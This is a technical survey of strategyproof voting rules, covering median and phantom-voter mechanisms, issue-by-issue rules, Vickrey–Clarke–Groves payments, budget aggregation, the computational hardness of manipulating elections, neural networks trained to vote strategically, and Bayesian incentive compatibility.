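Under majority rule, this protection can fail if a voter submits a ranking that does not fit the line, even when every voter's sincere ranking does. The rankings acb, bca and cab from the previous section are single-peaked on a line with c in the middle, but the first voter can still create a cycle by reporting abc. The median rule avoids this problem because each voter submits only one point.

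Dasgupta and Maskin suggest drawing a winner at random from the top cycle in such cases, and they prove that the rule is still strategyproof on every domain without cycles. But they define a gain on the assumption that the risk of a worse winner will deter a voter from lying. Under Gibbard's stricter definition for lottery rules, the first voter's lie would count as a gain, because it gives that voter's favourite a chance of winning.

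### Reasons for the median besides strategic voting

Nakada and Yoshimura (2026), in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, reach the median without assuming that the rule is strategyproof. They ask how a group should choose if it cannot rely on knowing voters' full rankings, and they allow the rule to return several options. They require that if a majority might prefer some option to one of the winners, given what is known about the peaks, that option must win too. They also require that changes in the most extreme peaks have no effect as long as the centre stays the same. For an odd number of voters, the median is the only efficient rule that meets both requirements. Its insensitivity to extreme peaks is a drawback for anyone who thinks that strong wishes should count. In the committee example, the result is 30 whether the highest peak is 90 or 31.

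Lederer extends the median to voters who report a range of options they like. His endpoint-median rule replaces each range with two ballots, one at each end, and takes the median of all the ballots. Suppose three friends are choosing a time for dinner. One can come between 18:00 and 18:30, another between 19:00 and 19:30, and the third between 19:00 and 21:00. The median of the six endpoints is 19:00, so dinner is at 19:00. If each friend's range contains the times that friend likes best, and the friend likes times less the further they are outside it, nobody can gain by reporting a false range.

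### Are real preferences single-peaked?

Exact single-peakedness is unlikely in a large election. With seven candidates, only 64 of the 5,040 possible rankings fit any given line, and one voter with any other ranking breaks the pattern. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) cites only one earlier attempt to measure how far real elections are from being single-peaked, in which Sui and colleagues found that most were far from it.

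A less strict measure is the largest share of voters whose rankings fit one common line. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) used it in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* to test whether discussion makes preferences more single-peaked. Their data came from nine Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of people answer questions about an issue, spend a weekend discussing it in small groups and questioning experts, and then answer the same questions again. The polls covered thirteen issues, including electricity supply in Texas and whether Australia should become a republic.

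On average, the share rose by 10 percentage points. It rose by 13 points on the ten issues that had received less public attention and barely changed on the three prominent ones. The largest increase, from 52% to 80%, was on whether and how towns around New Haven should share tax revenue, where the four options have a natural order from full local control to compulsory sharing. The share rose by an average of 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and by 5 points among the others. Most groups did not come closer to agreeing on a favourite, but people seem to have become clearer about what they disagreed on.

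With three options and no ties, at least two thirds of the voters always fit some line, so the 65% that List and colleagues found for the British monarchy shows no common structure. With four options the minimum is one third, and with five it is 13%. After deliberation, about a third of the participants still fitted a common line in the two Texas polls with five options. The best-fitting line also changed during the weekend on eight of the thirteen issues, which is awkward for a median rule because somebody has to fix the order of the options before anyone votes.

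Majority cycles, which Dasgupta and Maskin's condition rules out, are much rarer than departures from a line. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, reconstructed the rankings of over 400,000 people from surveys on 253 national elections in 59 countries. Respondents had rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella found no cycle in any of the 212 parliamentary elections. They found one among the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011, but it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters.

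These results show that a pairwise majority winner almost always exists when people state their real preferences, but not that majority rule is strategyproof in those elections. Dasgupta and Maskin's condition restricts which rankings voters can hold, and a national electorate probably violates it, with some voters holding each of the three rankings that make up a cycle. Majority cycles are rare because too few voters hold the necessary rankings. If the winner's lead over some rival is small, a group of voters could still create a cycle by ranking that rival falsely high.

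## Several issues, approval and payments, from 1983

The median rule works when the options lie on one line. A council that sets spending on both parks and libraries has two lines, and the obvious extension is to take the median on each. Suppose three members want to spend, on parks and libraries respectively, (10, 50), (30, 20) and (60, 40). The median for parks is 30 and the median for libraries is 40, so the council spends (30, 40), which no member proposed.

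### One median for each issue

Preferences over several issues are separable if what a voter wants on one issue does not depend on the result on the others. If the council members' preferences are separable, and single-peaked on each issue, nobody gains by lying. By lying, a member can only move a median away from their peak, and a worse result on one issue cannot improve the result on the other.

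Border and Jordan proved the converse in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters* (1981, published in a journal in 1983). If a rule always picks a point that is everyone's ideal, it is strategyproof for separable preferences only if it decides each issue separately, using a rule of the kind Moulin found for a single line. The rule can differ between issues. In *Strategy-proof rules for the choice of multiattribute alternatives*, Barberà describes a rule for three people that takes the median on the first issue and the lower of the first two people's peaks on the second. If their ideals are (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 4), the result is (2, 1).

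In *Generalized median voter schemes and committees* (1993), Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti found that issue-by-issue rules of this kind are also the only strategyproof ones under a looser version of single-peakedness. This version requires only that a voter prefer x to y if x lies between y and the voter's ideal on every issue. For example, a member whose ideal for parks is 30 may prefer 20 to 40 when libraries get little, and 40 to 20 when libraries get a lot.

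Even this version excludes a member whose best amount for parks falls steadily as spending on libraries rises. Suppose member 1 would ideally spend 50 on each, but wants 1 less for parks for every 2 extra spent on libraries. Member 2 wants the result to be as close as possible to 30 for parks and 50 for libraries. The rule lets member 2 set the amount for libraries, then sets parks at the amount member 1 considers best given that choice. If both are honest, parks and libraries each get 50, which is 20 away from member 2's ideal. If member 2 instead reports 58 for libraries, parks get 46, and the distance falls to about 18.

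Border and Jordan used a two-voter case like this to explain their negative theorem, which shows that if preferences allow the issues to interact, only dictatorial rules are strategyproof, however tightly the interaction is limited. They were less sure why, but the cause may be that voters divide the same decision into issues in different ways. Redefining the issues, for example as total spending and the split between parks and libraries, can always make a single voter's preferences of this kind separable.

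Zhou (1991), in *Impossibility of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Economies with Pure Public Goods*, proved that a strategy-proof rule must be dictatorial whenever a decision has more than one dimension and voters may hold any continuous and convex preferences. Convexity means that a mixture of two options is never worse than the worse of the two. Economists commonly assume it when they study spending on public goods, so for them the useful exceptions to dictatorship are largely limited to decisions with one dimension.

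### Electing any number of candidates

A club that can admit any number of new members decides yes or no on each candidate. Preferences are separable if each voter regards every candidate as either good or bad, whoever else joins. In *Voting by Committees*, Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991) found all the rules that are strategyproof for separable preferences and can elect any set of candidates. Under these rules, each candidate has a list of winning coalitions and is admitted if every member of at least one coalition votes in favour. A rule that also treats all voters alike and all candidates alike is voting by quota, which admits everyone who gets at least q votes. A voter's ballot on one candidate affects only that candidate, so voting for the good ones and against the bad ones is always best.

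The result can still be bad for everyone. The table adds values to an example from the 2017 survey by Barberà and colleagues, in which three voters choose among three objects with a quota of two.

| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 | All three objects | No objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Each object has two supporters, so the group chooses all three, although every voter would rather have none. No voter can get a better outcome by changing only their own vote. For example, if voter 1 stops supporting object 1, they lose something they like and still get object 3.

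Coalitions can manipulate voting by quota. If voter 1 drops object 1 and voter 2 drops object 3, only object 2 passes, and both voters' values rise from −1 to 1, while voter 3 ends up with −3. But voter 1 can gain more by breaking the bargain. If only voter 2 keeps it, objects 1 and 2 pass, and voter 1 gets 2 while voter 2 gets −2.

The rules also depend on every set of candidates being a possible result. Aswal, Chatterji and Sen proved in *Dictatorial Domains* (1999, published in a journal in 2003) that ruling out a single set leaves only dictatorial rules. For example, if a club has two candidates, x and y, and must admit at least one, the possible results are x alone, y alone, and both.

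| What the voter thinks of the candidates | Possible rankings of the three results |
|---|---|
| x good, y bad | x, both, y |
| y good, x bad | y, both, x |
| Both good | both, x, y, or both, y, x |
| Both bad | x, y, both, or y, x, both |

The table contains all six rankings of three options, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies directly. The rankings in the last row come from voters who would rather admit nobody. The other four rankings are single-peaked on a line with "both" in the middle, so the median rule works again if there are no such voters. Barberà describes a 1997 theorem that covers the general case. If every voter's ideal is among the permitted results, the strategyproof rules are the issue-by-issue medians that can never produce a forbidden result.

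### How few rankings bring dictatorship back

To prove their result for larger clubs, Aswal and colleagues showed that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem holds with far fewer rankings than it assumes. They call two options connected if a voter could rank either one first and the other second. A domain, meaning the set of rankings voters may have, is linked if the options can be listed so that the second is connected to the first and each later option is connected to at least two earlier ones. On a linked domain with three or more options, any strategyproof rule that always elects a unanimous favourite is dictatorial.

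The condition concerns only the top two places in each ranking, so a linked domain can be very small. With m options, 4m − 6 rankings are enough, which for ten options is 34 of the 3,628,800 possible. The proof starts with two voters and three options that are all connected to one another, and shows that one voter dictates among them. It then adds the remaining options one at a time, using each new option's connections to two earlier ones to show that the same voter still dictates. The result does not apply to single-peaked preferences, because an option on a line is connected only to its immediate neighbours, so no three options are all connected.

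Aswal and colleagues also gave a condition that guarantees a strategy-proof rule without a dictator: everyone who ranks option a first must rank option b second. The rule elects voter 1's favourite unless it is a, in which case voter 2 chooses between a and b. Voter 1 therefore always gets their first or second choice, and cannot get a by lying if voter 2 prefers b. With three options, leaving out any one ranking satisfies the condition, so dictatorship is unavoidable only if all six rankings are possible. The rule is only a modest improvement on dictatorship, though, because voter 1 still decides nearly everything.

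With more than three options, the exact boundary between domains that force dictatorship and those that don't is hard to find. Chatterji and Zeng (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Non-dictatorial Unidimensional Domains*, proved that the condition on a and b identifies every domain in one broad class that does not force dictatorship. Panda, Pramanik and Saxena (2025), in *Local Strategy-Proofness and Dictatorship*, describe the general question as still open. They mention a known domain that forces dictatorship over four options with only eight rankings, two fewer than the 4m − 6 rankings in the earlier result.

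Panda and colleagues prove that only dictatorial rules are strategyproof when each voter's preferences may be either single-peaked or single-dipped. Single-dipped preferences have a worst point on a line and improve in both directions away from it, as when residents along a road want a waste dump far from their homes. Strategyproof rules without a dictator do exist when all voters have single-peaked preferences, or when all have single-dipped ones.

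### Approval when options are only good or bad

Approval voting was not strategyproof in the earlier example because voter 1 ranked three options at three different levels. It is strategyproof if every voter sorts the options into good and bad and does not care which good option wins.

Suppose the honest ballots elect w, which some voter considers bad. A lie helps this voter only if it elects an option g that the voter considers good. The voter's honest ballot already approves g and not w, so any other ballot leaves g with the same number of approvals or fewer, and w with the same number or more. Since w beat g before, either on approvals or on the tie-break, w still beats g.

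The argument also covers coalitions. If everyone in a coalition gains when g replaces w, they all already approved g and rejected w, so changing their ballots cannot help g against w.

People looking for a meeting time may well have preferences of this kind, because a time either suits them or does not. Voters in an election usually have a favourite and others they merely accept. A single option that a voter ranks between the best and the worst is enough to make strategic voting possible again.

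### Paying for influence

A group can also use payments to encourage its members to report their preferences honestly. The best-known method is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule. William Vickrey described a special case for auctions in 1961, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves generalised it in the early 1970s. Each person reports how much money each option is worth to them, and the group chooses the option with the highest total. Each person then pays the amount by which their participation reduces the value the others get.

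| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Y | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

X wins with a total of 7. Without person 1, the group would choose Y, which is worth 5 to the other two. X is worth only 1 to them, so person 1 pays the difference of 4 and keeps a net gain of 2. The group would still choose X without person 2 or without person 3, so neither pays anything.

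Lying does not help because the payment aligns each person's interest with the group's. Person 1's net gain from any option is its total value to all three people, minus the 5 that the other two could have had on their own. Person 1 cannot change that 5, so they want the option with the highest total, and an honest report leads the rule to choose it. If person 2 claims that Y is worth 7, Y wins with a total of 8. But person 2 must then pay 5, because X is worth 6 to the others and Y is worth only 1 to them. Y is worth only 4 to person 2, who would have been better off with X and no payment.

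This is consistent with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. An outcome now consists of an option and a list of payments, and voters cannot rank outcomes in just any order, because everyone prefers to pay less and is indifferent to what others pay.

In 1979 the economist Kevin Roberts showed how much freedom payments give. Suppose there are at least three possible options, people may attach any values to them, and each person's utility is the value of the option minus the payment. A rule without chance can then make honesty best for everyone only if it chooses the option a with the highest

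w<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub>(a) + … + w<sub>n</sub>v<sub>n</sub>(a) + c<sub>a</sub>,

where v<sub>i</sub>(a) is the value of a to person i, the weights w<sub>i</sub> are fixed numbers that are not negative and not all zero, and c<sub>a</sub> is a fixed bonus for option a. Setting every weight to 1 and every bonus to 0 gives the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, and giving one person all the weight produces a kind of dictator. Payments therefore allow many more rules than voting alone, but only ones that add up values.

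A group that cares most about its worst-off member, for example, would choose Z in the table. No payments make that rule strategyproof, as an example with two options shows. Suppose the first person values a at 5 and b at 3. If the second person values a at 1 and b at 2, the rule picks b, where the lower value is 2 rather than 1. The second person will be honest only if b costs them at most 1 more than a. If they instead value a at 4 and b at 6, the rule picks a, where the lower value is 4 rather than 3. They will then be honest only if b costs at least 2 more than a. The price difference can't depend on their own report, since they would then report whatever made their preferred option cheaper, so no price difference works in both cases.

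The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule also has practical limits. The 4 that person 1 pays must leave the group, because giving it to the others in a way that depends on their reports could give them a reason to lie. If the money is wasted, the three people are left with a net value of 3, half of what Z would have given them without payments. The rule also assumes that utility is linear in money, so an extra unit matters equally to everyone at any level of wealth. In practice, person 1 cannot honestly report 6 if they have only 3 to spend, and a rich person's mild preference can outweigh a poor person's urgent need.

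Collusion is another weakness. If persons 2 and 3 both claim that Y is worth 10 to them, Y wins with a total of 20. The group would still choose Y if either of them were left out, so neither pays anything. If only one of them lied, that person would pay a charge larger than the gain from lying. When both lie, person 2 gets a value of 4 instead of 1, and person 3 gets 1 instead of 0, while the total true value falls from 7 to 5.

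### Dividing a shared budget

Cities that let residents help set the budget may ask each of them to propose how to divide a fixed sum. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, studied how to combine these proposals when each voter wants to minimize the total difference, across all projects, between the result and their own proposal. Taking the mean gives voters a reason to exaggerate, as it does when they choose a point on a line. If the median is taken for each project instead, the medians may not add up to the budget.

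| | Parks | Roads | Schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Median for each project | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Mean | 53.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| Independent markets rule | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The medians here add up to 120. Freeman and colleagues solved the problem with phantom voters that move. In their independent markets rule, the phantoms for three voters are at 0, t, 2t and 3t for every project. When t is 0, four of the seven numbers for each project are 0, so every median is 0. The rule raises t until the medians add up to 100, which here happens at t = 25. For parks, the seven numbers are then 0, 0, 25, 50, 75, 80 and 80, and the median is 50.

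Voters can't gain by lying, even though they can influence where the phantoms stop. Suppose a voter lies and the phantoms stay where they were. Each median can then only move away from the voter's own figure, as on a single line. Let D be the total of these movements. The medians now add up to at most D away from the budget, so when the phantoms move to restore the sum, they shift the results by at most D in total. This shift can at most undo the harm the lie did to the voter.

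In the example, voter 1 gains under the mean by proposing 100 for parks and nothing for anything else, which reduces the total difference from 53.3 to 46.7. Under the independent markets rule, the same lie leaves the result at (50, 25, 25).

The argument works for any phantoms that start at 0 and rise continuously to the whole budget, and Freeman and colleagues call all such rules moving phantom mechanisms. One of them minimises the total difference between the result and all the proposals, which tends to favour majorities. If 100 voters want to spend everything on one project and 99 want to spend it all on another, the first project gets the whole budget. The independent markets rule gives each project a share equal to its share of the voters whenever every voter wants to fund only one project. Freeman and colleagues proved that no moving phantom mechanism with this property is efficient,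 so some other division can be better for one voter and worse for none. Only the moving phantom mechanism that favours majorities is efficient.

The proportional property applies only when every voter wants to fund a single project, so *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) uses a broader measure, the distance between a rule's result and the mean of the proposals. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (2026) compares eight moving phantom mechanisms by the welfare they give voters. Other strategyproof rules exist, but *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) reports a 2024 proof by the computer scientist Felix Brandt and others that no strategyproof rule is both proportional and efficient if voters care about the total difference between the result and their own proposal. Strategyproofness, proportionality and efficiency are compatible under another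 model of voters' preferences.

The protection against lying also depends on voters caring equally about every project. If voter 3 proposes 100 for roads, the independent markets rule gives parks 53.3, roads 26.7 and schools 20. The total difference from voter 3's true wishes rises from 100 to 106.7, but roads get more than before, so voter 3 gains by lying if they care mostly about roads.

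## Whether computation makes manipulation too hard, from 1989

Random ballot, the median rule and payments all remove the reason to lie. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick argued in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (1989) that a voting rule that allows useful lies may still be safe in practice if finding them takes too much computation.

Bartholdi and colleagues imagined a voter who knows every other ballot and wants a particular option to win. The voter could try every possible ballot, but ten options can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways and thirty in more than 10<sup>32</sup>. The rule is therefore hard to manipulate only if there is no much faster way to find a ballot that works. Voters rarely know every other ballot, but Bartholdi and colleagues assumed this because a rule that is hard to manipulate with full information is no easier to manipulate with less.

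The measure of difficulty comes from computer science. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. A method is fast if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

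### The greedy method

For many familiar rules there is a shortcut, which Bartholdi and colleagues called greedy manipulation:

1. Put the option you want to elect, the target, at the top of the ballot.
2. For the next place, look for a remaining option that can go there without beating the target, and put it there.
3. Repeat until the ballot is full. If no remaining option fits at some point, the target cannot win.

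In the earlier five-voter Borda count example, three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a. One of a's supporters wants to elect a. The other four ballots give a 4 points, b 6 and c 2. The voter puts a first, which brings it to 6. Second place is worth 1 point, which would put b ahead of a with 7 but give c only 3, so the voter puts c second and b last. That leaves a and b tied at 6, and a wins the tie-break. The resulting ballot, a, c, b, is the lie described in the first section.

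Under plurality, only first place counts, so the first step determines whether the chosen option can win. A voter who wants the best possible result runs the method for each option in order of preference. With ten options, each run takes at most 45 checks.

The method never misses a winning ballot. Suppose it gets stuck although some ballot would elect the target, and let u be the unplaced option that this ballot ranks highest. Because the ballot ranks all the other unplaced options below u, u does at least as well there as it would in the next free place. The target beats u on the winning ballot, so it would also beat u in that place. The method could therefore have placed u next, which contradicts the assumption that it was stuck.

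This argument works for any rule that gives each option a score and meets two conditions. A ballot must affect an option's score only through the set of options it ranks below that option, and adding options to that set must never lower the score. Copeland's rule and maximin qualify, as does any weighted sum of their scores and Borda points.

### Rules without a shortcut

Bartholdi and colleagues found that the method fails for a rule used in chess tournaments, Copeland's rule with a tie-break that elects the tied option whose defeated rivals have the highest total Copeland score. Under this rule, the order of two options near the bottom of a ballot can decide which of them beats the other, and this changes the tie-break scores of the options that beat them. A voter therefore can't fill the places on the ballot one at a time.

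In the proof, the voter wants to elect c, but several rivals are tied with c on the main score. Each rival has beaten three particular options and will catch up with c on the tie-break if all three win their last pairwise vote. These last votes are between separate pairs of options that are otherwise tied, so the voter's ballot decides each one. The voter must choose a loser in each pair so that every rival has at least one loser among its three. With 40 pairs there are about a trillion combinations, and logic puzzles of this form are NP-hard.

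In 1991 Bartholdi and James Orlin proved that the single transferable vote is also NP-hard for one voter to manipulate. If no option has a majority of first places, this rule eliminates the option with the fewest and transfers each of its ballots to the next remaining option ranked on it. Ireland uses the rule to elect its president, and Australia uses it to elect its House of Representatives. Bartholdi and Orlin thought it was the only rule in actual use that resisted manipulation in this way.

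The greedy method fails here because it starts by ranking the target candidate first, which can make that candidate lose. Suppose four voters rank c first, three report a, c, b, and three report b, a, c, and an eleventh voter wants to elect c. If this voter ranks c first, a and b tie with three first places each, the tie-break eliminates b, and a beats c by 6 to 5. If the voter ranks b first instead, a is eliminated, its ballots pass to c, and c beats b by 7 to 4.

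### Coalitions and weighted votes

These hardness results require the number of options to grow without limit. With three options, a voter has only six ballots to try. Even a coalition of ten has only 3,003 combinations of ballots to try, because it doesn't matter which member casts which ballot.

*When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?* (Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang, 2007) showed that the problem can be hard even with few options if votes carry different weights, as shareholders' votes do. The veto rule, which elects the option with the fewest last places, is a simple example. Suppose the other shareholders have cast 99 votes against a and none against b or c. A coalition that wants a to win holds indivisible blocks of 62, 54, 38, 26 and 20 votes. If b and c each get 100 votes against them, a wins. Any other division leaves one of them with 98 or fewer, because every block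 has an even number of votes. The coalition must therefore find blocks that add up to exactly 100, such as 62 and 38. That is easy with five blocks, but dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums is NP-hard in general. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* adds that the difficulty disappears if the weights are small numbers.

The problem becomes hard at three options under the veto rule, the Borda count and the single transferable vote, and at four under Copeland's rule and maximin. In a knockout tournament of pairwise votes, it becomes hard at seven options if the organisers draw the pairings after the vote. It never becomes hard under plurality, since all the members should vote for the target. Stopping an option from winning is often easier than electing one. Under the veto rule, the Borda count, Copeland's rule and maximin, a weighted coalition can quickly work out whether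 it can block an option, however many options there are.

The complexity of manipulating the Borda count with unweighted votes remained unsettled until Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011) proved, in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation*, that the problem is NP-hard for two voters acting together. One of their examples shows the difficulty. Two voters report c, a, b, d and b, c, a, d, which gives a 3 points, b 4, c 5 and d none. A coalition of two wants to elect d, and ties go to d. Both members rank d first, for 6 points. Each must also give 2, 1 and 0 points to the other three options, and d wins only if a gets at most 3 more, b at most 2 and c at most 1. These limits add up to 6, exactly the number of points the two members must give those options.

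If each member in turn ranks the weakest rival second and the strongest last, the first reports d, a, b, c. This brings a, b and c to 5 points each, so whichever the second member ranks second finishes with 7. The ballots d, b, a, c and d, a, c, b work instead, because they leave a, b and c with 6 each. With many options, finding two rankings that add up to a required list of totals is NP-hard.

### How rare the hard cases are

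NP-hardness means that no fast method solves every case, assuming P ≠ NP, as most experts believe. A fast method may still solve nearly all of them. Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged this and replied that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem has the same weakness, since it guarantees that a manipulable profile exists but not that such profiles are common. Their reply is weaker now, because later theorems show that manipulable profiles cannot be very rare, while experiments suggest that computationally hard cases are very rare.

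Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, tested the rule Bartholdi and Orlin had recommended. He improved a search method by Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang that follows the count round by round. The voter's ballot matters only when it can save the option about to be eliminated, so the search branches only then, into two possibilities. Once the ballot has saved an option, the search doesn't branch again until that option is eliminated. In the worst case the work grows as 1.62<sup>m</sup> with m options, which is more than 10<sup>26</sup> for 128 options.

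In Walsh's random elections with a fixed number of voters, the work grew as only about 1.008<sup>m</sup>, where m is the number of options. With 128 voters and 128 options, the improved search took three minutes on average on an ordinary computer of the time. He found much the same when voters' rankings resembled one another, and when he sampled real votes from a university hiring committee and from ten teams of scientists who ranked 32 trajectories for a NASA spacecraft. The slower searches involved many voters and many options, where a single voter could hardly ever change the result.

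Walsh also studied weighted coalitions under the veto rule. He found hard cases when the other votes were so alike that the election was deadlocked, but even one independent voter made the problem easy again.

For the Borda count, Davies and colleagues proposed a method that compares how many points each rival can still receive with how many ballots are left to fill. In 99% of about 32,500 random elections with up to 128 options, it found the smallest coalition that could succeed. The simpler method of ranking the weakest rivals highest, which failed in the example above, never needs more than one member beyond that minimum.

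These methods are each built for a particular rule, so they leave open whether some other rule is usually hard to manipulate. Conitzer and Sandholm found in 2003 that a preliminary round of pairwise votes makes many rules NP-hard for a single voter to manipulate. But in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate* (2006), they gave a reason to doubt that any sensible rule is hard to manipulate in most cases.

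They described a method that can be applied to any voting rule. The coalition picks ballots at random and sees which option, w, would win. For each other option x, it then checks which option would win if all its members ranked x first and w last. This finds every option the coalition can elect if two conditions hold. The coalition must be able to elect either of exactly two options, and, if x can win at all, ranking x first and w last must stop w from winning.

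Conitzer and Sandholm argued that most manipulable elections meet both conditions, because a near tie between three options is much rarer than one between two, and a ballot that ranks x first ought to help x. Their experiments with common rules supported this. The argument can fail for perverse rules, such as one that counts a ballot only if it contains the solution to a hard arithmetic problem, but they did not consider such rules satisfactory.

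### Neural networks that learn to manipulate

The methods so far require knowing how everyone else votes. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested how well a voter can manipulate with information closer to an opinion poll. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks, in 26 sizes, to vote in simulated elections with 3 to 6 candidates and 5 to 21 voters. Each network received one voter's utilities for the candidates and one kind of information about the electorate, then chose a ranking to submit. With six candidates, there were 720 possible rankings.

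There were six kinds of information:

- each candidate's number of first places
- the order of the candidates by first places
- the winner of each pairwise vote
- the margin of each pairwise vote
- the order of those margins by size
- the winner if everyone voted honestly

Holliday and colleagues measured a voter's average gain in utility over honest voting, as a share of the gap between the voter's best and worst candidates. They compared this with the gain of an ideal manipulator who knows every ballot and always finds the best reply. They generated voters in three ways: with independent random utilities, with rankings scattered around a common one, and with positions on a plane and a preference for nearby candidates.

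| Rule | How it picks a winner | What the networks achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | most first places | large gains |
| Borda count | most points | large gains, even for fairly small networks |
| Black's rule | pairwise majority winner, or the Borda winner if there is none | substantial gains, apparently because of the Borda step |
| Instant runoff (single transferable vote for one seat) | repeated elimination | small gains, though an ideal manipulator does well |
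| Minimax | the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest | among the smallest gains |
| Split Cycle | ignores the narrowest majority in each cycle and elects whoever is then unbeaten | among the smallest gains |
| Stable Voting | a version of Split Cycle that leaves fewer ties | hardly any gain with 11 voters, more with 10 |
| Nanson's rule | repeatedly eliminates candidates with fewer Borda points than average | gains in two kinds of electorate, none when voters were points on a plane |

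Large enough networks could gain by manipulating under all eight rules when voters had random utilities or rankings scattered around a common one, even when given only the winner of each pairwise vote. Adding the margins made little difference except under the Borda count and Black's rule. With six candidates, first-place counts were almost useless except under plurality. Networks told only who would win if everyone voted honestly got 30–40% of the ideal manipulator's gain under instant runoff, but almost nothing under minimax or Split Cycle, where they sometimes did worse than an honest voter.

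The networks learned to manipulate Nanson's rule profitably, although doing so is NP-hard. This is weak evidence about whether hardness works as a defence, because with at most six candidates a voter who knows the other ballots can try every possible ranking (at most 720). Under instant runoff, the networks were limited mainly by a lack of information. The experiments also covered only one strategic voter among honest ones, and each network handled a single rule and a single size of election. The approach doesn't extend beyond six candidates, because the number of rankings grows too fast.

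Holliday and colleagues suggest that people could use a neural network to help manipulate an election. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang earlier raised a similar concern about software that votes on people's behalf. They pointed out that an expert has to write the strategy only once, and anyone can then copy it, including people who would never have worked it out themselves. They also expected software to find more manipulations than people do, and voters in anonymous online settings to have fewer scruples about using them. Such software does much of the computation for the voter, but it still needs good information about how others will vote.

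## Truthfulness under uncertainty about other voters, from 2004

Strategyproofness does not depend on how much voters know about the other ballots. A rule violates it if a voter could gain by lying at a single preference profile, even if no voter could ever tell that this profile had occurred. Two weaker requirements are that honesty is best on average, given what a voter believes about the other ballots, and that no voter can gain more than a trivial amount by lying.

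### Honest on average

d'Aspremont and Peleg (1988), in *Ordinal Bayesian Incentive Compatible Representations of Committees*, introduced the standard version of the first requirement. Each voter attaches a probability to every combination of the other ballots and assumes that the others vote honestly. A rule is ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible for these beliefs if an honest ballot always maximises the voter's expected utility, for any utilities that fit their ranking. This is Gibbard's test for lottery rules, except that the chance comes from the voter's uncertainty and not from the rule.

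A voter could be certain of every other ballot, so a rule meets the weaker requirement for all beliefs exactly when it is strategyproof. The weaker requirement therefore helps only if voters' beliefs are restricted in some way.

Majumdar and Sen (2004), in *Ordinally Bayesian Incentive Compatible Voting Rules*, showed that if each voter thinks every other voter is equally likely to hold any ranking, truthful voting maximizes each voter's expected utility under a large class of rules. As Mishra (2014) states the result in *A Foundation for Dominant Strategy Voting Mechanisms*, it holds for any rule that treats all options alike and under which a winning option still wins if a voter moves it up one place in their ranking.

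If neither the other ballots nor the rule favours any option, an option's chance of winning depends only on where the voter ranks it. By the second condition, ranking an option higher never lowers that chance. Honesty is therefore best, as it is under the Borda lottery. The economist Semin Kim similarly found that when nothing distinguishes the options beforehand, essentially any rule based on rankings that is efficient on average also makes honesty best on average.

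### Why almost any other belief brings dictatorship back

Plurality with three voters shows that the uniform belief is a special case. Suppose voter 1's choice wins if all three name different options. This rule treats the options alike, unlike an alphabetical tie-break. Voter 2 ranks a, b, c and thinks voter 1 is equally likely to name any option. If voter 2 names a or b, c wins only if voter 1 names c and voter 3 names a different option from voter 2.

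| Voter 2's belief about voter 3 | Voter 2 names | a wins | b wins | c wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c equally likely | a | 55.6% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| a, b and c equally likely | b | 22.2% | 55.6% | 22.2% |
| a 30%, b 40%, c 30% | a | 53.3% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| a 30%, b 40%, c 30% | b | 20% | 60% | 20% |

Under the second belief, naming b lowers the chance that c wins, so voter 2 gains by lying if they like b almost as much as a. The same is true if voter 2 thinks voter 3 is even slightly more likely to name b than a.

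Majumdar and Sen proved that this fragility is general. Suppose there are at least three options, voters' rankings are independent of one another, any ranking is possible, and a unanimous favourite always wins. A rule that passes the test for even one "generic" belief is dictatorial. A belief is generic if no two different sets of combinations of the other ballots have exactly the same total probability. Any other belief satisfies at least one of a finite list of equations, so a belief chosen at random is practically certain to be generic.

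In Mishra's version of the argument, as in Gibbard's proof for lottery rules, swapping two neighbouring options on a ballot cannot change the chance that any third option z wins. Because the belief is generic, z must then win against exactly the same combinations of other ballots before and after the swap. So the winner can only change from the option that falls to the one that rises, even at a profile the voter thinks very unlikely. Any lie is a series of swaps that raise less preferred options, so no lie ever helps. The rule is therefore strategyproof, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies.

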